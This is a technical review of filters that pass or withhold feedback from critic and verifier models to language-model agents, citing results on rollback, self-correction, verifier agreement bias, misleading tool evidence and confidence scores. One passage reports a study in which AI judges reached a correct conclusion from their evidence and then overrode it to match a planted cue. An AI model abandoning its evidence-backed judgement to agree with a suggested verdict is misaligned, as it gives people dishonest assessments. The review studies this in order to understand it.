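# Filtering unreliable feedback from verifier and critic models before it reaches language-model agents

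## Actors, critics and the point at which feedback can be withheld

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web or running a command. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers often pair the agent, called the actor, with a second model, called the critic, that checks its steps and tells it what to fix. The actor and critic can be the same model with different prompts. Critics make mistakes, and an actor that follows mistaken feedback may discard correct work.

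A feedback filter sits between the critic and the actor and either passes on or withholds each piece of feedback. Most filters use a confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely the feedback is to be right, and withhold anything that scores below a chosen threshold.

### The loop, step by step

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, a system that has every part of this arrangement. The actor takes an action and the environment returns an observation. Both go into the trajectory, a running record of the task description, actions and observations. The critic then reads the trajectory and reasons in writing about whether anything has gone wrong. On long tasks it reads from back to front so that it reaches the most recent error first. If it finds nothing wrong, the actor carries on.

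If the critic does find an error, it writes feedback that names the wrong actions and explains what is wrong with them. The filter then scores the feedback by the average probability that the critic assigned to the tokens (word fragments) it wrote, and discards feedback that scores too low. The actor never receives the discarded text. An actor's fallback is what it does when it receives no feedback, and in GA-Rollback the fallback is to keep going.

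Feedback that clears the threshold triggers a rollback. The system resets the environment and replays the actions before the earliest error, with a limit on how far back it can go. The actor then picks a new action with the feedback as input. The system allows at most six rollbacks per task to prevent an endless loop.

Going back is meant to remove the mistake from the trajectory. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model Llama-3.1-8B confuses a butter knife with a knife. The mistaken thought stays in the trajectory and soon leads to an invalid command to pick up a knife.

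Rollback needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and many real environments can't. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that an agent can't undo sending an email or deleting a file. A milder option is to let the action stand and add a warning to the record. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares this with rollback. Its critic scores the chance that the whole run will fail, so the system intervenes when the score is above 0.6, rather than below a threshold. An actor that is answering a question may have no environment to restore, and can just revise its answer. In *SAFE* (2026), a separate verifier checks each step of a chain of reasoning against the supplied evidence and sends feedback when a step is invalid.

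All of these systems give feedback while the task is under way. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) instead gave it between attempts. After a failed trial, a model writes down what went wrong, and the actor reads that note at the start of the next trial. Developers also use verdicts on single steps when training agents, to help work out which steps deserve credit for a success. Training can average over many noisy verdicts, but a filter is useful during a task because one wrong message goes straight into the record from which the actor chooses its next action.

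### Verdicts, critiques and exact checkers

A verdict is a yes-or-no or numerical judgement of whether a step or answer is right, while a critique explains what is wrong and perhaps how to fix it. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given only expressions that equal 24, the model calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but labelled 79.1% as correct, so it rejected some expressions whose value it had calculated correctly. The opposite failure also occurs when a critic correctly judges that something is wrong but misidentifies the error, so a high score for verdicts doesn't guarantee good advice.

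The evidence is mixed on how much a critique adds to a bare verdict. Stechly and colleagues had an exact checker respond to GPT-4's answers at several levels of detail, on 100 problems per task. In graph colouring (giving connected points different colours), GPT-4 eventually solved 38% of the problems when told only that its answer was wrong, 37% when told the first error, and 34% when told every error. They concluded that the amount of feedback makes little difference. Their own results for Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, don't fit that conclusion well, since success rose from 60% with the bare verdict to 87% with the first error named.

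Other studies lean towards detail. In *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), one model drafts an output, criticises it and rewrites it. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, specific feedback scored 43.2 and generic feedback 31.2. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) deals with agents that call tools and sometimes invent the details they fill in. On unfamiliar datasets, blocking suspect calls without a specific explanation raised the precision of those details from 52.5% to 62.3%, but recall fell from 26.6% to 21.3%, because the agent had no idea what to change. With a specific critique, precision reached 66.8% and recall came back to 25.3%. (The margins of error on the recall figures are nearly three points each way, so the recovery is less certain than the gain in precision.)

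The checkers in Stechly and colleagues' experiments were ordinary programs. One evaluated the arithmetic, another looped over the graph and compared colours, and a third executed the plan. Such programs are sound, meaning they never reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, so their feedback needs no filter. Few agent tasks allow for a sound checker, since no program can determine whether a given web search was a sensible next move. The other tasks need a learned critic, either a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or a model trained for the job. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic by fine-tuning a model of 0.6 billion parameters on 7,636 steps from agent runs, each labelled by whether its run eventually succeeded.

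*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets a language model consult a search engine or a code interpreter before it criticises an answer, so the critique is based partly on outside evidence.

### What a filter can get right and wrong

We call a piece of feedback right if the error it reports exists, and a false alarm if it doesn't. The filter can pass or withhold either kind, so there are four possible outcomes.

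| | The feedback is right | The feedback is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The filter passes it | The actor learns of a real mistake | The actor may abandon good work |
| The filter withholds it | The actor loses a useful correction | The filter spares the actor a false alarm |

Suppose a critic writes ten pieces of feedback, six right and four wrong. The right ones have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the wrong ones have scores of 0.88, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.75, the filter passes five pieces, four of which are right.

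Precision, the share of passed feedback that is correct, is 4 out of 5, or 80%, compared with 60% without a filter. Recall, the share of correct feedback that gets through, is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 lets through one more correct piece and one more incorrect piece, which raises recall to 5 out of 6 (83%) but lowers precision to 5 out of 7 (71%).

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right piece of feedback scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the right piece scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. A value of 0.5 means that the scores rank no better than chance, and 1 means that every right piece outranks every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all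 ten would leave it unchanged, even though 0.95 would become 0.475. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how well the scores match how often the feedback is right.

Vasudev and colleagues' critic reached an AUROC of 0.936 on 1,372 held-out samples. This high score measures how well the critic distinguishes runs that will fail from runs that will succeed, not whether a warning at a given step would be useful to the actor.

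Recall can mislead in a similar way, because the critic and the filter each have their own. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) defines the critic's recall as the share of incorrect responses that the model flags, and pairs it with specificity, the share of correct responses that the model leaves alone. Suppose the actor in the example made twenty mistakes, and the critic's six correct pieces of feedback each caught a different one. The filter passes four of the six, so its recall is 67%, but the actor receives feedback on only four of its twenty mistakes. Without a filter it would receive feedback on six, and no filter can raise that number, because a filter can only remove feedback the critic has given.

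This limit matters in practice. When Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine on maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left almost nothing to filter, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.0%. Much stronger critics still miss many mistakes in long tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in long agent runs that people had labelled. At best, a model found it in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

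### The test environments

Four benchmarks recur in this research.

- HotpotQA consists of questions about Wikipedia that need facts from several articles.
- ALFWorld is a text-only simulation of a home, with chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent looks for a product that fits a request and earns a reward between 0 and 1.
- GAIA poses questions for a general assistant, which call for web browsing, other tools and sometimes images.

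The difficulty of ALFWorld can vary greatly between studies. Without a critic, Qwen-3-8B completed 5.8% of tasks in Vasudev and colleagues' set-up, which allowed 15 actions, while Qwen2.5-14B completed 78.3% in Li and colleagues' set-up. A critic that helps in one of these settings is therefore helping a very different actor from the one in the other.

### From early gains to doubts about the critic

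The first results, in 2023, were encouraging. Self-Refine improved scores by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, with maths the exception. Reflexion added 22 points on ALFWorld over twelve rounds, and 20 on HotpotQA. CRITIC raised ChatGPT's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) by 7.7 points across three question-answering datasets.

Later that year Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, looked at where such gains came from. In several earlier experiments the loop had access to the correct answer and stopped as soon as the model got there. Under that rule GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, it fell to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. The gap between the two conditions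 bears directly on filtering. Access to the correct answer keeps every false alarm from doing damage, as a perfect filter would. (It also keeps the model trying when its answer is wrong, which no filter can do, so the gap overstates what a filter could win back.)

Some of the other gains came from weak initial instructions. One Self-Refine task is to write a sentence containing a long list of given words. When Huang and colleagues wrote a clearer initial instruction, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

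Stechly and colleagues used exact checkers to identify GPT-4's wrong verdicts, so they could see which part of the loop was failing. As its own critic, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, and its success rate on that task fell from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, it rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans, and self-criticism raised its success rate from 40% to 55%. Replacing GPT-4 with the exact checker as critic raised success to 38% on graph colouring and 60% in Blocksworld, even when the only feedback was that an answer was wrong.

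*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and reached the same conclusion from a wider body of work. Models revise well when feedback is reliable, but producing reliable feedback is the bottleneck. The survey found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. External tools helped, as did fine-tuning on large datasets, often with more than 100,000 examples.

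These results come from older models, mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, and the blanket pessimism about self-correction has not held up. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that self-correction raised the pooled score on every benchmark they tried. The largest gains came on logic puzzles whose solutions are simple to verify, where self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors and spoiled a correct answer in at most 2.1% of cases. Results were less favorable on harder multiple-choice reasoning, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

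Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found the same unevenness across 29 open-weight models. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Revision can also overturn many correct answers even when it raises accuracy substantially. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K while overturning 19.1% of its initially correct answers.

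Training seems to help the critic more than size does. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after practising verification. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that a 4-billion-parameter verifier, trained on mistakes they had labelled by hand, located failures in long agent runs better than frontier models many times its size.

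## How critics go wrong and what wrong feedback does to an agent

A critic can fail an actor in four ways. It can report an error that doesn't exist (a false alarm), approve work that contains an error (a missed error), identify a real error but explain it wrongly, or give sound advice that the actor can't carry out. Of these, a filter can remove only false alarms without any loss to the actor.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of all four from an agent supervised by a critic on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on simulated websites. In one task, the user would accept an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent gave a correct one. The critic then told the agent to find the cheapest option across both states. The agent couldn't find its way back to Ohio and ran out of steps, so the false alarm made it fail a task it would have passed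 if the critic's message had been withheld.

In another task, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched, put a product in its cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. Ordinary critics approved the run. A filter can't help with a missed error like this, because an approval contains no correction to pass on or withhold.

In a task about counting red keys in a picture, the critic correctly objected that the agent had stopped too early. It missed that the agent had also miscounted the keys and was commenting in the wrong place, so an agent that followed the advice would still have failed. A filter that estimates only whether an error exists would probably pass this feedback. A filter that also scored the explanation could withhold it, but the agent would then lose a correct warning along with the incomplete advice.

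In the last example, the critic told the agent to calculate shipping costs before leaving a review. The advice was good, but the agent responded with a series of poor actions and never recovered. Measuring the critic's accuracy can't reveal this kind of failure, because the weakness is in the agent.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often several of these faults occur in ten command-line agents that check their own solutions, so the same model is both actor and critic. To find out whether each agent's check was right, the team rebuilt its first complete solution in a fresh environment and graded it. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of those they caught. Out of every 100 wrong solutions, the agents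 missed roughly 39, caught but failed to fix 31, and repaired 30.

A perfect filter would have changed none of those three numbers, because it could only have suppressed the false alarms, which were about 7% of error reports. These agents probably raised so few false alarms partly because they could run tests before reaching a verdict. By contrast, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph colouring when it judged them without an outside check.

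Agents also differ in how well they use feedback. Luo and colleagues' agents repaired between 23.65% and 75.68% of detected errors. *CAST* (2026) reports that ordinary tool-calling agents resist a critic's feedback about twice as often as agents trained to work with a critic. Even a correct verdict can do some harm if it is too vague. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an outside check after each failed submission raised coding agents' completion rates by 8 to 16 points, but the repairs also raised the rate of regressions (working features that break) by 3 to 9 points.

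### Critics that approve too readily

Andrade and colleagues' main finding is about missed errors. They collected about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena and from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications. They gave the screenshots and actions from each run to multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and each model labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as approval. The team took the correct answers from the benchmarks' own scripts, after fixing errors in VisualWebArena's. The fixed scripts matched human labels 98% of the time on a separate set of runs.

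Every model leaned towards approval, which the team called agreement bias. The table shows results for five of them, with and without the team's remedy, self-grounded verification (SGV).

| Verifier | Failed runs rejected | Successful runs approved | Failed runs rejected, with SGV | Successful runs approved, with SGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 96% | 51% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 96% | 65% | 92% |
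| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% | 87% | 85% |

The obvious fixes did little. The team tried 28 wordings of the scoring question, but the verdicts stayed lopsided, and web search didn't help either. A majority vote over repeated samples couldn't help on failed VisualWebArena runs, because Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right verdict in only 48% of samples. When the team asked for a confidence score instead of a label, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale, although the agent had succeeded in only about 47% of runs.

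The bias was worse when the verifier was weaker than the agent. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 28% of the failed runs by an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of them. A developer who pairs a strong agent with a weaker verifier should therefore expect the verifier to miss many errors.

Self-grounded verification splits the judgement into two model calls. In the first, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot, but not the agent's actions, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it receives that description and the whole run, and gives its verdict. For the deodorant task, the description included sorting the results by price and proceeding to checkout. Given this description, the verifier detected that the agent had never compared prices.

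The description helps much more when the model writes it in a separate call from the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of failed VisualWebArena runs with no description, 49% when it wrote the description and verdict in a single response, and 71% when it used two calls. The team's explanation is that a model that has already seen the run writes a description to match it.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for checks on single actions. Its verifier lists the ways a proposed action could be wrong before testing any of them. The agent completed 81.6% of tasks this way, compared with 72.7% when the verifier came up with possible errors during testing.

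Stricter verification causes more false alarms. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 10% of successful runs without SGV and 16% with it. Some of these rejections are debatable. For example, the benchmark's scripts accept a run in which the agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest. The stricter verifier rejects that run because the agent never checked the item was the cheapest, which is a fair criticism of the agent's method even though the outcome was correct.

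Most of these false alarms did not cause the agent to fail. In one task, the agent had to find the engine hours of a red boat. The verifier rejected its correct answer twice, first because it hadn't searched for the boat and then because it hadn't opened the listing. The agent did both and gave the same answer a third time. Across the benchmark, the stricter verifier wrongly rejected a correct result in 7.4% of tasks. The agent still succeeded in most of these (6.6% of all tasks) and failed in the rest (0.8%), so about one false alarm in nine turned a correct result into a failure.

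Feedback from self-grounded verification (SGV) helped the agent more than feedback from an ordinary verifier. The agent completed 45% of VisualWebArena tasks alone, 46% with the ordinary verifier and 54% with SGV. On OSWorld the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. The ordinary verifier added so little because it seldom flagged errors, and it accepted flawed work in 30% of VisualWebArena tasks.

Agreement bias may be easier to fix than these results imply. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* reports that a verifier built by Microsoft researchers for computer-use agents almost never approves failed runs, while two earlier verifiers approved more than 45% and 22% of them. It scores the process and the outcome separately, using criteria that don't overlap, and considers every screenshot.

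### Misleading evidence compared with no evidence

When a critic misses an error, the actor is no worse off than it would be without a critic, but misleading information can make it worse off. Measuring that harm requires comparing the agent with one that receives no information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that use tools.

The agent answers questions by searching a Wikipedia-like environment in at most eight steps. Only the text a search returns changes between conditions, while the prompt, available actions and sampling settings stay the same. In the clean condition, the search returns faithful evidence. In the shuffled condition, it returns paragraphs from pages other than the one requested. In the no-feedback condition, it returns no evidence, so the agent has to rely on what the model already knows.

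The team used HotpotQA and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. They also ran a small pilot on GSM8K with a calculator whose whole-number results were off by about 10%. The last column below is the no-feedback score minus the misleading score, which is the most a perfect filter could recover if all the evidence were misleading.

| Task and model | Faithful | None | Misleading | Most a filter could win back |
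|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1), Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1), Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 17.6 |
| HotpotQA (F1), Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| HotpotQA (F1), GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 49.9 |
| FEVER (accuracy), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 56.1 |
| FEVER (accuracy), Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K (accuracy), Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 38.0 |

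In every row, misleading evidence was worse than none. Among the models tested on HotpotQA, GPT-4o could answer the most questions from memory, yet it scored 2.8 with shuffled evidence. It used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps in that condition, so part of the drop may come from running out of steps rather than from believing false evidence.

Shuffled paragraphs are an extreme test, and two milder ones were run with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. In the plausible condition, every search returned a page on a related topic that didn't contain the answer, which is closer to how real searches go wrong. The agent scored 9.5, well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. In the conflicting condition, only the first search returned misleading evidence, and later ones worked normally. The agent scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored with faithful evidence throughout, so an early mistake did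 limited harm when good evidence followed.

The team also tested whether the first step predicts that a run will fail. They trained a logistic regression on surface features of that step, such as length, hedging words, and the overlap in wording between the question, the search query and the page returned. It predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.849 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the team applied the Qwen regression to runs from the conflicting condition, which it hadn't been trained on, the AUROC fell to 0.516, barely better than chance. A score that predicts failure when bad evidence persists can therefore fail to predict it when the agent has a chance to recover.

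More hedging in the first step went with failure, not recovery. An agent can express doubt about misleading evidence and follow it anyway.

The team tested two simple defences with 30%, 50% and 70% of the evidence corrupted, and they brought modest gains at best. Warning the agent in its prompt that tools may be unreliable added between 1.4 and 5.7 F1 points. The other defence, a filter, ran each search twice and passed the result only if the two versions shared enough words. Otherwise, it returned a message that there were no results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the filter never passed a corrupted result, yet it added only 0.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points at the three corruption levels. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points.

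Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that the agent must rely on its own knowledge once the filter rejects the evidence, and Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 that way. They looked for the same pattern within Qwen2.5-7B by splitting the questions into easy ones, which it could usually answer from memory, and hard ones, which it usually couldn't. At 70% corruption, the filter raised the success rate by 27.8 points on the 72 easy questions and lowered it by 2.7 points on the 220 hard ones. The loss on hard questions is too small to be statistically reliable, and the results didn't consistently meet the standard the team had set in advance, so they treat the pattern as suggestive.

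The filter's counts suggest that the gains were also small because it discarded good evidence. At 70% corruption, it passed only 106 of 1,279 results (8%), although about 30% of single search results should have been clean. Two independent searches are both clean only about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), which nearly matches the share that passed. Every result the filter passed was clean, but it discarded roughly 70% of the good evidence. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of this loss from that of a weak fallback.

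### From bad tool output to bad criticism

Zhang and colleagues corrupted tool outputs rather than a critic's feedback. When every search result was misleading, their agent had no good evidence to check the results against. An agent with a mistaken critic usually still has working tools and can look again, as the agent in the red boat example did. This is closer to the conflicting condition, where the agent mostly recovered, than to the shuffled one. The drop from 52.7 to 2.8 is therefore a poor guide to how a bad critic would affect GPT-4o.

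Withholding a critique also leaves an agent with more to fall back on than withholding tool output does, because the agent keeps all the work it has done so far instead of having only its memory. If a critic wrongly rejects a finished answer, the answer is by definition correct, so withholding the critique saves the task every time. Withholding a wrong rejection in the middle of a task preserves one correct step, but the agent still has to get the rest right on its own.

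Withholding wrong feedback can at best restore the result the actor would have reached without a critic. For a weak actor, that result is often a failure, however accurate the filter is. To measure a filter's value, a developer therefore needs to run the actor with no critic, with unfiltered feedback, and with filtered feedback.

An agent that can look again also won't necessarily rely on what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests judges that can inspect the work themselves, and adds a short cue about an earlier verdict to their instructions. The cue overturned many correct verdicts for every model on all five datasets. The proprietary models changed their verdicts more often when they investigated more. In their most common failure, the judge gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion, and then overrode it to match the cue.

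These models were judges, which can switch a verdict without producing new work, unlike an actor in the middle of a task. Their position is still close to that of an actor whose critic is wrong, and the result is less reassuring than the one-in-nine figure from VisualWebArena. The VisualWebArena prompt told the agent to revise its response only if it thought this appropriate, which may have made it easier to stand by a correct answer.

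### How good checkers had become by 2026

Many of the critics in these studies are well behind the best available in 2026. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tracked how quickly checkers improved at finding errors in economics papers that evaluate government policies. Their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers, far too many for people to check by hand. They created a classification of research errors called CRED and a benchmark that measures how many known errors a checker finds.

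The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a checker could find half the errors also fell roughly 90-fold in a year, which matters for a critic that has to run at every step of a task.

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single planted error. Checkers found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several, and long agent runs often contain several. A finished paper is also easier to check against a fixed list of error types than an unfinished task. Rahman and colleagues found in 2026 that the best frontier models they tested located the first mistake in fewer than a third of long agent runs. *BOBA*, from November 2026, found that models reviewing finished code barely beat chance.

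High recall also doesn't show how many false alarms a checker raises, and a feedback filter has to remove those. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied precision separately by having an expert judge whether the reported errors were real, but they used Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they selected it. The 99% recall for Codex 5.6 Sol therefore has no matching precision figure. The checkers' confidence scores didn't yet help much, because they were too poorly calibrated to show when a person could safely skip the review.

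## Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score helps a filter only if it predicts the right event. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest kettle in an online shop and puts the first search result in its cart. The critic writes that the agent chose the kettle without comparing prices. A score for this feedback could estimate how likely it is that:

- the critic would put the point in these words
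- the agent really did fail to compare prices
- putting this kettle in the cart brings the agent closer to finishing the task
- the agent will do better if it reads the feedback.

The answers can differ widely. If the agent never compared prices, the verdict is right. But the first kettle may happen to be the cheapest, in which case the action was good. If the agent also has few steps left, it might have a 70% chance of success if left alone and a 60% chance if it goes back to compare prices. The feedback would then lower the chance of success by 10 percentage points, even though a confidence score for the verdict should be close to 1.

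A filter should ideally use this expected gain or loss, which depends on both the actor and the critic, but the usual scores estimate something else.

| Source of the score | What the number estimates | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | The critic would write this verdict at this point in its text | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Average token probability | The critic would write these words | Token probabilities | Almost none |
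| Stated confidence | Whatever the prompt asks about | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement among runs | The critic would reach this verdict again | Text only | A full run per vote |
| Trained classifier | Whatever the training labels record | Labelled examples, sometimes the model's activations | Training, then very little |

### The probability of the verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When a critic is about to write "Correct" or "Incorrect", the probability of the word it chooses can serve as a score. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *VerifiAgent*, do this with a checker that can use a Python interpreter, a search engine or a logic solver before it gives its verdict. They divide the probability of the verdict token by the total probability of the five likeliest tokens at that position:

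score = p(verdict) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

Suppose "Incorrect" has a probability of 0.72, "Correct" has 0.18, and the next three most likely tokens have 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The five add up to 0.96, so the score is 0.72/0.96 = 0.75. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides by the total for the two permitted answers only, which gives 0.72/0.90 = 0.80 here. A filter with a threshold of 0.78 would withhold the feedback under the first formula and pass it under the second.

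The score covers only the verdict. When VerifiAgent rejects a solution, it also writes a reason and a suggested fix, but neither affects the score. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o revise rejected answers to a set of logic problems. Overall accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.3% when GPT-4o read only the verdict, but fell to 74.7% when it also read the reason. The verdicts were the same in both conditions, so a filter based on this score couldn't have distinguished the helpful message from the harmful one.

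They also report that the average score was slightly higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones. This comparison groups cases by whether the solution was correct, but a filter has to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

Critics often write an analysis before the verdict, and the analysis may settle the verdict before the critic states it. The verdict's probability can then be close to 1 even if the analysis is wrong. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found this with GPT-4.1-mini on three public datasets of claims to check against evidence. More than 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999, and their AUROC for distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones was between 0.37 and 0.52. For three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

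Verdict probabilities aren't always this poor. On the team's in-house checks of AI-written recruitment text, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.995, depending on the question. The form of the verdict also matters. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.84 for yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.55 and 0.60 for graded ratings.

### The probability of the words

Under the average that GA-Rollback uses, a four-token critique with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.70. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common alternative, which multiplies the probabilities of all T tokens and takes the T-th root. This gives 0.60 for the same critique. (Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by this number.)

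Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. In a 100-token critique, for example, 99 tokens might have a probability of 0.95 while the token that names the faulty step has a probability of 0.20. The average would be 0.943, barely below the 0.950 it would be if that token also had a probability of 0.95.

Token probability can even rank bad outputs above good ones. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it predicts that an agent's proposed action will advance the task. When they discarded the half of the web actions with the lowest token probability, the share of good actions fell from 19.4% to 12.4%. On phone tasks, the same kind of score worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75. These scores were for actions rather than critiques, but in both cases token probability measures how predictable the text is.

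### Confidence stated in words

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the critic for a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. The number can represent the critic's confidence in any claim, including that the feedback would help the actor, though the critic may have little basis for judging it.

Models tend to state too much confidence, probably in part because of how they are trained. A model learns to write "90%" as it learns to write any other text, by predicting likely words, and ordinary training doesn't penalise it if only 65% of the answers it marks "90%" are right. *ConfTuner* (2025) adds such a penalty, so that a model with a two-thirds chance of being right gets the most reward for stating 67%. A critic may also state higher confidence if it has just argued for a verdict, because it then generates the number from one-sided text. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues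 (2025) found in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that calibration improved when the prompt encouraged the model to express doubt in its reasoning, which fits this explanation.

Their results also suggest that stated confidence can stay almost the same when difficulty changes. One judge, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, was right 84% of the time on an easy benchmark and 55% of the time on a hard one. Its calibration errors imply an average stated confidence of about 84% on the easy benchmark and, if it was overconfident throughout, about 81% on the hard one.

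*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence merely repeats its token probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that stated confidence contains information the token probabilities lack. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the probability GPT-4o gave its chosen answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.90, better than its stated confidence did. But stated confidence helped to predict when the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the token probabilities. The experiment measured the model's confidence in its own answers, so the result may not apply to a critic judging another model's work.

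### Agreement among repeated runs

A developer can run the critic several times with some randomness and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. If eight out of ten runs report an error, the score is 0.8. This guards against mistakes that occur in only a few runs. Some systems send cases with a split vote to a stronger checker.

Running a critic repeatedly can't reveal an error that all the runs share, because the model, prompt and evidence stay the same and only the wording of the output varies. If the critic misreads a certain kind of page 95% of the time, about 95% of the runs will contain that misreading, and adding more runs will only give a more precise estimate of that rate.

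In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model had repeated in all 15 samples. On these, a score based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on wrong answers that varied. The first range is low partly because they selected those errors for their consistency. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones.

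Consistent errors were also common in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several altered versions of finance questions. In 60% of the cases where the model was wrong, its answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer to every version. Consistent answers were still wrong less often than inconsistent ones. The study's counts imply error rates of 6% and 34%, respectively.

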